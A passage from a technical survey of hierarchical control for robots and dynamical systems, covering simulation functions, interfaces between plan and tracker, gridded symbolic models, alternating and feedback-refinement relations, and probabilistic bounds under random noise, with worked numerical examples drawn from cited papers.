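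The bound depends on the initial mismatch and the largest command, but not on the length or shape of the plan. An engineer can therefore compute ε once, before planning, and the planner can then use any plan that respects the command limit. The engineer must also confirm that k stays within the motors' limits for every permitted command and every pair of states with V ≤ ε.

### A robot that tracks a moving point

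*Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, applies this to a robot moving in a plane. The robot starts at rest, and its position x obeys ẍ = u, where the acceleration u has size at most umax. The simple model is a point z that obeys ż = v, where the velocity v has size at most vmax. Unlike the robot, the point can change direction instantly.

Their interface is

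u = v/2 − ((1 + α)/(4α))(x − z) − ẋ,

where α > 0 is a design parameter. With α = 100 the middle coefficient is about 0.25. The first term accelerates the robot in the direction of the planned velocity. The second acts like a spring between the robot and the point. The third is a brake proportional to the robot's own velocity, and it keeps the spring from making the robot swing back and forth around the point.

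To bound the gap, let

r = √(‖x − z‖² + α‖x − z + 2ẋ‖²)

and V = max(r, 2vmax). With α = 100 and vmax = 0.2, this is the function that appeared in the ring example of the previous section. By definition r is at least the gap ‖x − z‖. Differentiating r² and substituting the interface gives

d(r²)/dt = −r² − 2(x − z) · v ≤ −r² + 2vmax·r,

so r decreases whenever it is greater than 2vmax. If the robot starts at rest on the point, r starts at 0 and the gap never exceeds ε = 2vmax.

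Fainekos and colleagues also show that the interface respects the acceleration limit if

(vmax/2)(1 + |1 − 1/α| + 2/√α) ≤ umax.

The table gives the results for α = 100. Fainekos and colleagues use the two higher speeds in their examples.

| Top speed of the point, vmax | Precision, ε | Acceleration needed, umax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.285 |

Faster plans need more clearance. A plan along the middle of a passage 2 units wide leaves 1 unit on each side, so the point may move at a speed of at most 0.5.

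Above α = 1, increasing α lowers the acceleration needed towards vmax and leaves ε unchanged, but it tightens the limit on the robot's initial speed. If the robot starts on the point but is already moving at speed s, then r = 2√α·s. For α = 100, the precision of 2vmax therefore holds only if s is at most a tenth of vmax.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the point moves in a straight line at speed vmax for a long time. The robot settles at the same speed, so its acceleration is zero and the three terms of the interface must cancel. The brake contributes −v and the first term v/2, so the spring must contribute the other v/2. With α = 100, this happens when the robot is 1.98vmax behind the point. For vmax = 0.2, that distance is 0.396, just under the bound of 0.4.

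A different interface could reduce this lag but not eliminate the error. If the point suddenly reverses while both it and the robot are moving at vmax, the robot needs 2vmax/umax to match its new velocity. During that time, the robot's position relative to the point shifts by 2vmax²/umax. The relative position must stay between −ε and ε, so the shift can be at most 2ε. No interface can therefore achieve a precision better than vmax²/umax, which is about 0.18 for the robot in the first row.

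Fainekos and colleagues use the moving point to plan tasks written in temporal logic, such as visiting several regions in order. Planning for the point involves two variables instead of the robot's four, so the planner has to divide the space into far fewer cells. They add that a margin larger than 2vmax can also cover the robot's width and other bounded inaccuracies.

*A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of arrangement as a contract between layers. Here the tracking layer guarantees a gap of at most 2vmax, as long as the planning layer never commands a speed above vmax. Two teams can then design the layers separately.

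### The general linear construction

Girard and Pappas's 2009 method covers any pair of linear systems that satisfy certain matrix conditions. Let the concrete system be ẋ₁ = A₁x₁ + B₁u₁ with y₁ = C₁x₁, and the abstract one ẋ₂ = A₂x₂ + B₂u₂ with y₂ = C₂x₂. The engineer needs two matrices P and Q such that

C₂ = C₁P,  PA₂ = A₁P + B₁Q.

The matrix P assigns a concrete state Px₂ to each abstract state x₂. The first equation makes the outputs of these two states equal. The second equation ensures that, if the command is zero and the concrete system starts at Px₂, the input Qx₂ keeps the concrete state equal to Px₂ as x₂ evolves.

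The engineer also needs a stabilising feedback K, a matrix for which all solutions of ė = (A₁ + B₁K)e decay to zero. There is then a symmetric matrix M and a decay rate λ > 0 with

M ≥ C₁ᵀC₁,  (A₁ + B₁K)ᵀM + M(A₁ + B₁K) ≤ −2λM.

The simulation function is V = √(eᵀMe), where e = x₁ − Px₂, and the interface is

u₁ = Ru₂ + Qx₂ + K(x₁ − Px₂).

Substituting the interface into the equations of motion shows why this works. The terms in x₂ cancel, leaving

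ė = (A₁ + B₁K)e + (B₁R − PB₂)u₂.

The first term shrinks existing errors at rate λ or faster, and the second is the only source of new ones. This gives

γ(‖u₂‖) = (1/λ) ‖√M(B₁R − PB₂)‖ · ‖u₂‖.

Any matrix R of the right size is allowed, so the engineer picks the one that makes γ smallest.

The second inequality for M contains products of the unknowns K and M, so it is not linear. Writing M̄ = M⁻¹ and K̄ = KM⁻¹ turns it into

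A₁M̄ + M̄A₁ᵀ + B₁K̄ + K̄ᵀB₁ᵀ ≤ −2λM̄.

For a fixed λ this is linear in M̄ and K̄, and a semidefinite program can find both at once.

Here the concrete system may be unstable as long as some feedback stabilises it, since K makes the errors decay. In verification, the unstable parts of the two systems had to match exactly. Rungger and Zamani prove that the two equations and the stabilising feedback are necessary and sufficient for the correspondence x₁ = Px₂ to yield a simulation function.

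The tracking robot fits this pattern. Its state is (x, ẋ), P maps the point z to the state (z, 0), and Q is zero. In each direction of the plane, B₁R − PB₂ is the vector (−1, R). Its first entry is −1 whatever R is, because acceleration directly changes the robot's velocity but not its position. The best choice is R = ½, which is the coefficient of v in the interface of Fainekos and colleagues. With λ = ½, the formula gives γ(‖v‖) = 2‖v‖, and so the same precision, 2vmax.

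### Plans that change speed gradually

A steady lag seems wasteful, since a robot needs no acceleration at all to move at constant velocity. It arises because P pairs a moving point with a robot at rest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, let the pairing depend on the command as well. They define the error as

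e = x₁ − Px₂ − Su₂

for a matrix S with C₁S = 0, so that S does not affect the output. For the robot, Su₂ is the state (0, v), which pairs a point moving at velocity v with a robot moving at velocity v. Setting S = 0 recovers the construction of Girard and Pappas.

If S and R also satisfy A₁S + B₁R = PB₂, the command no longer creates any error, and only changes in the command do:

ė = (A₁ + B₁K)e − Su̇₂.

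For a system with as many inputs as outputs, suitable S and R exist unless some nonzero constant state and input produce an output of zero. The long-run bound on the gap becomes ‖√M S‖ · max ‖u̇₂‖ / λ. It depends on how fast the planned velocity changes, but not on how fast the plan moves.

Huang and colleagues test this on a robot that moves along a line, with ε = 0.5. If the planned velocity changes by at most 0.0486 per unit of time, the error bound is 0.4. The remaining 0.1 allows for sudden jumps in the command. At each jump, the error bound just before it plus the jump's contribution must not exceed ε, which permits jumps of about 0.049 even when the error is at 0.4. (The condition printed in the paper takes the square root of the bound before the jump, but the derivation requires the bound itself.) The robot never needs an acceleration above 0.569, however fast the planned motion is.

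In one test, the planned velocity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 time units and then stays at 1. The gap remains below 0.5 with the new interface but not with the 2009 one. The lag explains the difference, since with the same feedback gains and the best R for S = 0, the robot would settle 0.85 behind the point.

The planner has less freedom under the new relation. The ordinary relation requires the robot to be able to follow every plan within the speed limit. A robot limited to an acceleration of 0.569 cannot do this for speeds up to 1 with ε = 0.5, because a sudden reversal shifts its position relative to the point by 3.5, and the permitted range from −0.5 to 0.5 is only 1 wide. The new relation requires only that the robot be able to follow some plans, and the planner must keep to the limits on u̇₂ and on jumps. In effect, the model has its own acceleration limit, which in this example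 is less than a tenth of the robot's, so reaching a speed of 1 without jumps takes more than 20 time units.

### Models that fit only roughly

The equation PA₂ = A₁P + B₁Q is restrictive. Smith, Arcak and Zamani (2020), in *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation*, point out that for some systems it holds only if the model has as many variables as the original, which defeats the purpose of the model. They allow a leftover matrix

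D = A₁P − PA₂ + B₁Q,

which adds a term Dx₂ to the equation for ė. The bound on the output gap then has an extra term that depends on how large Dx₂ becomes along the plan, and the planner has to keep Dx₂ small. This can be much easier than keeping x₂ itself small. In one application to a group of moving vehicles, Dx₂ contains only their relative positions, so the group can travel far as long as it stays in formation.

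A nonlinear example of theirs shows how cautious such bounds can be. The concrete system has two variables, with ẋ₁ = −1.5x₁³ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₂³ + u, and its output is their average. The model merges them into a single variable z with ż = −1.5z³ + u, and the interface passes the model's input on unchanged. Smith and colleagues prove that V = ½((x₁ − z)² + (x₂ − z)²), which here bounds the square of the output gap, satisfies

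dV/dt ≤ −V²/8 + (3/8)z⁴.

Once any initial error has died away, this limits the gap to about 1.3 times the largest value of |z|, which is larger than the model's own output. Under a constant input, however, x₁ and z settle at the same value and x₂ settles about 14% higher, so the actual gap is about 7% of z.

For general nonlinear systems, Kurtz and colleagues describe finding a simulation function and an interface as a difficult open problem. The sum-of-squares program of Smith, Yin and Arcak computes both for polynomial systems. As in the linear case, the unknown coefficients of V and k multiply each other, but the substitution that removed those products relied on V being quadratic and k linear. One can instead alternate between solving for V with the interface fixed and improving the interface with V fixed. Each step is a semidefinite program, but the process may not reach the best solution.

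### Wind, impacts and changing ground

The guarantee so far assumes that nothing but the interface acts on the concrete system. Kurtz and colleagues add a disturbance d to the linear case, so that ẋ₁ = A₁x₁ + B₁u₁ + B_d d. Neither V nor the interface has to change. The disturbance adds its own term to the bound:

ε = max{ V(x₁(0), x₂(0)), (1/λ)‖√M B_d‖ · max ‖d‖ + γ(max ‖u₂‖) }.

In a simulation, a robot must pass through a narrow passage to reach a goal. Its input controls the rate of change of its acceleration, so it has six state variables, while the simple model is again a moving point. Without disturbances, the margin ε is 0.2258. If a constant push, like a steady wind, acts on the robot and the planner still uses this margin, the robot hits the walls several times. Correcting ε for the push raises it to 0.6767, about three times as large. A plan with the larger margin keeps farther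 from the walls, and the robot reaches the goal without a collision.

Kurtz and colleagues also consider impulses, which change the state instantly, as when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground. No finite bound on d covers an impulse, but each one raises V by a limited amount, after which V decays until the next one. They state that if the impulses are at least 1/λ apart, the bound is the same as for a single impulse. Their test uses the same planar robot rather than a walking one, with pushes every 2.5 seconds and λ = 1.1, which gives ε = 0.678.

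The proof of this result wrongly treats the extra error after an impulse as falling at a constant rate and reaching zero after a time 1/λ. The inequality for V guarantees only exponential decay, so a fraction e^(−λT) of the extra error can remain after a time T. What remains from earlier impulses adds up, and the impulse term must be multiplied by 1/(1 − e^(−λT)). The correction is small in the example, where this factor is 1.07 and ε rises to about 0.71, but it is large for impulses exactly 1/λ apart, where the factor is 1.58.

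*Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (Song, Kurtz and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to systems that obey a different linear equation, plus a bounded disturbance, in each region of the state space. The interface uses a separate feedback gain for each region. In the paper's first example, a robot drives along a road with three parts. Compared with the first part, the same input has twice the effect in the second and half the effect in the third. The interface therefore halves the gain in the second part and doubles it in the third, so that the feedback has the same effect everywhere.

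The robot stays close to the moving point throughout, but the certificate is less well behaved than in the linear case. V increases when the point crosses from one part of the road to the next. About 7 seconds into the run, the robot itself moves back and forth across a boundary, and the computed bound switches rapidly between two values. The bound is also large compared with V. It depends on the size of the model's state as well as on its input, so the engineer has to know how large that state will get under the plan before computing the bound. Song and colleagues also allow the model to have its own regions, and they use three for a road with five parts.

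### Networks of subsystems

An engineer may want to simplify each part of a large system separately. When components share only their labels, as in the synchronous compositions described earlier, their precisions add. In a network, however, the output of one subsystem can be an input to another. If a subsystem deviates from its model, its neighbours receive a slightly wrong input and deviate from their own models. If the subsystems form a loop, the error feeds back into the subsystem that produced it.

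Consider two subsystems that feed each other. Suppose that their long-run errors satisfy

V₁ ≤ aV₂ + c₁,  V₂ ≤ bV₁ + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ come from the planner's commands, and a and b measure how strongly each subsystem's error affects the other. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives, if ab < 1,

V₁ ≤ (c₁ + ac₂)/(1 − ab).

With c₁ = c₂ = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, V₁ is at most 0.2. Raising a and b to 0.9 raises the bound to 1. If ab ≥ 1, the two inequalities give no bound. Control theorists call the requirement ab < 1 a small-gain condition.

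Rungger and Zamani prove a version for any number of subsystems, including nonlinear ones. If all the gains are linear, the condition is that the matrix of gains has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) less than 1. A network without loops always satisfies this. When the condition holds, the simulation function for the whole network is the largest of the subsystems' simulation functions, after suitable rescaling.

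The paper's example has four subsystems in a loop, with ten state variables in total, and replaces each subsystem with a one-variable model. The paper reports a spectral radius of 0.19 and an error bound of 0.85 for commands between −0.1 and 0.1. These figures correspond to a coupling strength of 0.2, although the paper prints 0.5. At 0.5 the spectral radius would be about 0.48, which still satisfies the condition but gives a weaker bound.

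The controller must keep the outputs of two subsystems in a corridor one unit wide while they repeatedly visit three target areas. A margin of 0.85 on each side would leave no room for a plan. Rungger and Zamani therefore compute a tighter bound that keeps a separate error for each subsystem instead of using only the largest. This lowers the margin to about 0.3 and leaves a strip 0.4 units wide for the plan.

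A program called SCOTS computed the controller for the four-variable model. SCOTS divides the state space into a grid, and Rungger and Zamani note that it could not have handled the original ten-variable system.

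## Finite models from which controllers are computed automatically

The moving-point models in the previous section have infinitely many states. A program such as SCOTS works instead on a symbolic model, a finite abstract system made by sampling time and gridding the states and inputs. A computer can search a finite model exhaustively, so it either finds a controller that meets the specification or shows that none exists for that model.

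### Three steps

*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) divides the method into three steps. The engineer first builds a finite model of the concrete system, along with a version of the specification strict enough to allow for the error between the model and the system. A program then computes a controller for the model. Finally, the engineer converts this controller into one for the concrete system.

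For example, let the concrete system obey ẋ = −x + u, where a switch sets u to 0 or 5 and holds it for one time unit. In that time x moves to 0.368x + 0.632u, since e^(−1) ≈ 0.368. Take the whole numbers as model states and round each result to the nearest one. The model then has these moves, among others:

| State | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
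| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the goal is to keep the model in states 1 to 4 forever. The program treats this as a game in which the controller chooses the input and, if that input could lead to several states, an opponent chooses which. It starts with the permitted states and repeatedly deletes any state from which the model could leave the remaining set whatever input the controller chooses. In this example it deletes nothing. The controller must choose 5 in state 1 and 0 in state 4, and may choose either in states 2 and 3. If the goal is instead to reach a target, the program works backwards, first finding the states that can reach the target in one step, then those that need two, and so on.

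We control the concrete system by applying the same inputs to it. A theorem explained below implies that, at every sampling instant, its state is then within 0.79 of the model's state and therefore between 0.2 and 4.8.

If the goal is to stay in states 2 to 4, the program deletes state 4 in the first round, because its inputs lead to 1 and 5. It deletes states 2 and 3 in the second round, which leaves nothing. Because the two systems are approximately bisimilar, it follows that no controller can keep the concrete system between 1.8 and 4.2 at every sampling instant. If one could, the model could follow the concrete system to within 0.79 and would never leave states 2 to 4, which is impossible.

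### The grid inequality

The theorem comes from Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*. It requires incremental stability, which they define with two functions β and γ. If x and y are trajectories under the inputs u and v, then at every time t

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t) + γ(max ‖u − v‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The function β bounds what remains of the initial gap and falls to zero as t grows. The function γ bounds the effect of using different inputs, and γ(0) = 0.

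The engineer chooses a sampling time τ, a spacing η for the state grid and a spacing μ for the input grid. From a grid point q, the model applies a gridded input for time τ, computes where the concrete system would go from q, and moves to the nearest grid point. Pola and colleagues prove that the sampled concrete system and the model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε.

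The proof pairs every concrete state x with every grid point q within ε of it. When the concrete system applies an input for time τ, the model applies the nearest gridded input, which differs by at most μ. After the step, β(ε, τ) bounds what remains of the initial gap, and γ(μ) bounds the effect of the input difference. Rounding to the grid adds at most η/2. The inequality keeps the total at or below ε, so the new states are also paired. If the model moves first, the concrete system copies its input exactly and the γ term disappears.

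For ẋ = −x + u, β(r, t) is e^(−t)r. If u takes only finitely many values, the model can include them all, so μ = 0. With τ = 1 the inequality becomes

ε ≥ 0.368ε + η/2,

so η can be at most 1.264ε. The example above has η = 1, which gives ε ≈ 0.79. For ε = 0.1, η can be about 0.126, and the interval from −10 to 10 then needs 159 cells. A system with four such variables needs 159⁴, or about 6.4 × 10⁸. Halving ε would multiply that number by about 16.

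The sampling time also affects the size of the model, because a short step leaves more of the old error in place:

| Sampling time | Largest spacing for ε = 0.1 | Cells for one variable | Cells for four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 1,051 | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 0.126 | 159 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 0.190 | 105 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |

Longer steps make the model smaller, but they give the controller fewer chances to change its input. The guarantee also covers only the sampling instants, so the engineer has to bound the motion between them separately.

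Pola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states and inputs grows exponentially with dimension. A stable system can sometimes be modeled without a grid, because the effect of its initial state fades over time. Suppose one two-position switch drives four copies of ẋ = −x + u, all of which start between −10 and 10. After five time units, the last five switch positions determine every variable to within 10e^(−5) ≈ 0.07. A model whose states are the 32 possible sequences of five positions is then enough for ε = 0.1. *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) gives gridded and grid-free constructions for systems with random noise, and a criterion for choosing the smaller model.

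### A pendulum

Pola and colleagues test their method on a pendulum with strong friction, using a motor torque as the input. With τ = 2 seconds, η = 0.4 and a very fine input grid, they report a precision of 0.25. Their model has 25 states, which cover angles and angular velocities between −1 and 1. They use it to plan a 12-step sequence of two kinds of swing. In their simulation, the pendulum stays within 0.25 of the plan at every sampling instant.

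However, the paper's β decays too fast. After 2 seconds, it leaves less than a tenth of an initial gap, but near the hanging position, friction slows the pendulum's return so much that about half of a small gap in the angle remains. With the correct decay, η could be at most about 0.19, so the model would need at least 121 states. This plan still worked in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee the precision of 0.25 for every plan on the 25-state model.

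### Switched systems

In a switched system, the controller can only choose the mode. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) replaces β with a function V of two states, much like a simulation function. In every mode, V decays at a rate of at least λ between any two trajectories. The paper pairs states when V is small enough, rather than when the distance is at most ε. A temporary increase in the distance then does no harm, and any sampling time works if the grid is fine enough.

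Their main example is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by opening and closing a switch. Its two state variables are a current and a rescaled voltage. With a decay rate of λ = 0.014 and τ = 0.5, each step removes only about 0.7% of the old error, so ε is about 145 times the largest rounding error.

The controller has to keep the current near 1.5 and the rescaled voltage near 5.75. The program solves the game on a rectangle of model states, with the current between 1.3 and 1.7 and the voltage between 5.7 and 5.8. The concrete system then stays within ε of this rectangle. With a grid spacing of 0.025, the rectangle contains 85 grid points, but ε is 2.6, which is too large to be useful for a region 0.4 wide. With a spacing of 0.00025, ε falls to 0.026 and the model has 642,001 states. Building this model and computing the controller took less than 60 seconds in MATLAB.

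If no single V works for all modes, switching quickly between stable modes can make the whole system unstable. Girard and colleagues handle this by requiring the controller to stay in each mode for at least 2 time units. Each state of the model must then include the current mode and how long the controller has been in it, which multiplies the number of states by 8. The model in their example has 7,696,008 states, with ε = 0.34, and the whole computation took about 130 seconds. They point out that putting the waiting time into the specification instead would allow a smaller model.

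### What is lost without stability

Pola and colleagues show that ẋ = x has no approximately bisimilar symbolic model at any precision ε. A gridded model has countably many states and the concrete system has uncountably many, so some model state must be paired with two different concrete states. Each concrete state has only one possible successor, so when the model moves, its new state must be paired with both successors. But for ẋ = x, as noted earlier, the distance between two different concrete states keeps growing. Once it exceeds 2ε, the model state's output cannot be within ε of both.

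Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010) prove in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* that a finite model related to the system in a weaker way can still exist. They let β grow with time and require only that it stay finite. The model may move from q to any grid point that could represent the outcome from some concrete state within ε of q, rather than only to the nearest grid point. This makes the model nondeterministic, so the controller has to allow for every possible successor. To keep the model finite, the engineer restricts it to a bounded region and removes any input that might lead outside.

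Every concrete trajectory then has a counterpart in the model, but some model trajectories have no concrete counterpart. A controller that achieves a goal on the model also achieves it on the concrete system to within ε, but failing to find a controller for the model no longer shows that the goal is impossible.

For example, let ẋ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and let the goal be to keep x between −1 and 1. With a sampling time of 1, x moves to 2.718x + 1.718u. If η and ε are both 0.5, the construction of Zamani and colleagues allows every successor within 1.86 of the computed one. That range is 3.7 wide and the permitted interval is 2 wide, so some successor lies outside the interval under every input, and the program finds no controller. The concrete system can still stay in the interval if it starts between −0.6 and 0.6, because a controller can easily bring x back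 to within 0.1 of zero at every step. With η and ε reduced to 0.1, the program finds a controller for the model states from −0.6 to 0.6.

Zamani and colleagues steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles to a target square 0.5 units wide, where it must stay. Under their printed rule, with η and ε both 0.2, the successors of every input spread over 0.95 units in each direction, so a controller could not guarantee that the model stays in the square, even though the vehicle can stop. They report finding a controller, so their software presumably used a tighter estimate of the successors, which their theorem permits. They name the size of these models as the method's main limitation.

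### When disturbances also choose

An ordinary simulation relation requires only that the concrete system have some move that matches each move of the model. This requirement is too weak if a disturbance affects the outcome. Suppose a valve has a single command, after which it either opens or jams, but in the model it always opens. The valve simulates the model because opening is one of its possible moves. But a controller cannot ensure that the valve opens, so a plan made for the model may fail.

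An alternating simulation relation takes this into account. For every related pair of a concrete state x₁ and an abstract state x₂, and for every abstract input u₂,

there is a concrete input u₁ such that, for every concrete successor x₁′ of x₁ under u₁, there is an abstract successor x₂′ of x₂ under u₂ with x₁′ and x₂′ again related.

The controller chooses u₁ and the disturbance chooses x₁′. The model must include an abstract successor for each outcome, so the model of the valve would have to include jamming. The approximate version also requires the outputs of related states to be within ε. For deterministic systems, this version coincides with ordinary approximate simulation. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) develops a two-way version for incrementally stable systems with disturbances.

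### How much the controller must know at run time

Alternating simulation guarantees that a correct concrete controller exists, but that controller may be hard to implement. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, point out that the controller needs the exact concrete state, whereas real sensors often give only a rounded or noisy value. They add that the controller may have to contain the whole symbolic model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

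The controller needs the model because one concrete state may be related to several abstract states. This happens whenever cells overlap, as they do in the construction of Pola and colleagues, where a state can be within ε of more than one grid point. The plan may be valid for only one of these abstract states. To determine which one, the controller has to store the previous abstract state and input and look up their possible successors in the model.

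Reissig and colleagues propose feedback refinement relations to solve both problems. Every input that the model permits in x₂ must also be permitted in each related x₁. If the concrete system applies that input, *every* abstract state related to the outcome must be among the model's successors. The controller can therefore pick any abstract state that fits the measurement and look up its input in a table. This also works with noisy sensors if the relation includes every abstract state that a sensor might report. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) points out that feedback refinement is a special case of alternating simulation.

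The drawback is that all concrete states in a cell receive the same input, so the controller is piecewise constant. Calbert and colleagues object that this wastes information if the exact state is available. If trajectories move apart, the states reached from one cell under a single input spread over many cells, and the game on the model may become too large to compute or impossible to win.

The effect can be large, as in the system ẋ = x + u. With a sampling time of 1, a constant input v spreads a cell of width 0.1 around q to a width of 0.27, which can touch four cells. A controller that measures x exactly can instead apply v − 1.58(x − q), which sends every state in the cell to the same point. The correction never exceeds 0.08.

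The corrections are simple here because the system is linear. For general nonlinear systems, Reissig and colleagues consider the design of such low-level controllers an open problem, and their own method does not need them.

Calbert and colleagues compare five relations, two of which they introduce, by the controllers each allows. In their example, a system on a line has to get from the first of five cells to the last in as few steps as possible, and two of the cells in between overlap.

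| Relation | What the controller uses at run time | Guaranteed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | exact state, previous abstract state and input, the model's moves | 3 |
| Predictive simulation | the same, but it chooses the next abstract state before the system moves | 3 |
| Feedforward abstraction | exact state and an abstract path that can be fixed in advance | 3 |
| Memoryless concretization | exact state | 4 |
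| Feedback refinement | abstract state | – |

The memoryless controller needs an extra step because the first move ends where two cells overlap, and it has to allow for the state being in either one. The alternating controller avoids this step because it stores which cell it was steering toward, the one nearer the goal. The predictive controller uses the exact state, so it can sometimes finish in 2 steps when that state is in a favourable part of a cell. The example relies on corrections within cells, which feedback refinement does not permit.

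Their main theorem connects each relation to a control architecture, meaning the information that passes between the abstract controller, the interface and the concrete system. A relation of a given type exists if and only if an interface with the corresponding architecture works for every controller of the abstract system. For predictive simulation and feedforward abstraction, the interface must also satisfy a technical condition. Reissig and colleagues had already proved such an equivalence for feedback refinement.

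All five relations therefore produce correct controllers, and the choice between them depends on the hardware and the dynamics. If the sensors report only which cell the system is in, and the controller must work for any specification, the model has to satisfy feedback refinement. If exact measurements are available and the system is unstable, corrections within cells can make the game much easier. If the cells do not overlap, alternating simulation and memoryless concretization are equivalent, so the objection about memory no longer applies. If the model is deterministic, alternating simulation is equivalent to feedforward abstraction, so the engineer can fix the abstract path in advance, as with the pendulum. But building a feedforward abstraction generally requires feedback that makes trajectories converge.

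Removing the need for memory makes the model less precise. In a two-dimensional illustration by Calbert and colleagues, the same state and input have 4 successors under alternating simulation and 15 under memoryless concretization.

### Better grids and conclusive failures

Two papers from August 2026 try to reduce the number of unrealistic trajectories in symbolic models, or to make failures on such models informative again.

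*S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of cells fixed and moves the grid lines. It uses the simulation metric in both directions. The distance from the concrete system to the model must be zero, so that the model includes every concrete trajectory. The distance from the model to the concrete system measures how far the model's unrealistic trajectories can deviate from the concrete ones, and the method tries to make it small. This second distance is slow to compute and does not vary smoothly as the grid lines move, so the method instead follows the gradient of a smooth approximation over a limited number of steps.

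The program moves grid lines rather than individual cells, which keeps the search manageable. For four variables with 159 intervals each, it adjusts 636 widths to determine all 6.4 × 10⁸ cells. In three case studies, the approximation correlated strongly with the true distance, and minimising it made the models more accurate. The method requires an existing controller, such as a neural network, so it helps to verify controllers rather than compute them.

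*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. Some models of traffic flow and small power grids have this property. For goals that remain satisfied if the whole trajectory is lowered, such as "the temperature never exceeds 25°", the paper constructs two finite models. A controller for the upper model yields one for the concrete system, and if the lower model has no controller, neither does the concrete system.

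We can model the unstable system ẋ = x + u on a grid, rounding each new state up in one model and down in the other. The input u must be at least −1, and the goal is to keep x at or below 2, starting from 1.1. The best input is always u = −1, which takes x to 2.718x − 1.718 after one time unit. With a grid spacing of 0.5, the upper model starts at 1.5 and moves to 2.5, so it fails. The lower model starts at 1 and stays there, so it succeeds, and we still can't tell whether a controller exists for the original system. With a spacing of 0.1, the lower model goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3. It fails even with the best input, which proves that no controller can achieve the goal.

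Saoud and colleagues show how to choose a grid spacing that brings the two models within any desired distance of each other. To their knowledge, incrementally stable systems were previously the only class for which failure to find a controller on a symbolic model was conclusive. They also build both models from sampled data when the equations are unknown.

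## Random disturbances and models learned from data

Every precision so far has been a worst case over bounded disturbances. Engineers often describe wind or sensor errors as random noise instead, and the usual choice, normally distributed noise, has no upper limit. Let a real system obey

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + w(t),

where t counts steps and w(t) is a new normal random number at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Let the model be x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t). If both start at the same state, the gap between them is typically about 0.1. But w can take any value, so no finite ε covers every run, and over an unlimited time the gap exceeds any given level with probability 1. An engineer could assume that w never exceeds ten standard deviations, but then ε would be 2, which is about 17 times the typical gap.

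A useful bound has to allow a small probability of failure. One approach changes the condition on the simulation function, and another adds a second tolerance to the relation.

### Functions that do not increase on average

Julius and Pappas (2009), in *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, keep the simulation function V but require only that it not increase on average. Abate (2011), in *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes*, restates their definition for systems that move in steps. V must be at least the *squared* output gap, and for every input of the first system there must be an input of the second such that

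E[V(x₁(t+1), x₂(t+1))] ≤ V(x₁(t), x₂(t)),

where E is the expected value given the present states. The values of V along a run then form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its present one. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is an example.

To derive a bound, let V₀ be the starting value of V and choose a gap r that the systems should not reach. Follow V until it first reaches r², and from then on hold it at the value it had at that moment. The held value still does not increase on average, so its expected value after n steps is at most V₀. It is at least r² in the runs that have reached r² and at least 0 in all others, so r² times the probability of having reached r² is at most V₀. This is true for every n, and V is at least the squared gap, so

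P(the gap ever reaches r) ≤ V₀/r².

With probability at least 90%, the gap therefore stays below √(10V₀) forever, and with probability at least 95% it stays below √(20V₀).

For a numerical example, let the noise be proportional to the state, so that x₁(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.1w)x₁(t), where w now has standard deviation 1. The model is still x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t), and both start at 1. The function

V = (x₁ − x₂)² + 0.0136x₁²

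works, because its expected next value is 0.25(x₁ − x₂)² + 0.01354x₁². It starts at 0.0136, so the chance that the gap ever reaches 0.5 is at most 0.0136/0.25, or 5.4%. The true chance is only about one in a million. The bound is so loose because it uses only the average of V and ignores how rarely a normal random number is very large.

The term in x₁² is necessary because the squared gap alone is zero when the states are equal, and the noise then pushes them apart. Abate nevertheless proposes the squared gap alone for a similar pair of systems.

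For safety, Julius and Pappas add this failure chance to the risk computed for the simple model. With U as the unsafe set and the worst inputs for each system,

P(T₁ ever enters U) ≤ P(T₂ ever enters N(U, r)) + V₀/r².

If the simple model has a 1% chance of entering the unsafe set enlarged by r = 0.5, the real system's risk is at most 6.4%. A larger r reduces the second term of the bound but enlarges the unsafe set further.

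For linear systems with noise proportional to the state, V can be quadratic, and its coefficients can again be found by solving linear matrix inequalities. Julius and Pappas compute V only for systems without other inputs, since inputs would turn the condition into a game. They simplify a six-variable system with random jumps in three alternative ways, removing either two variables, the continuous noise, or the jumps. They describe the resulting bounds as not very tight but of the right order of magnitude.

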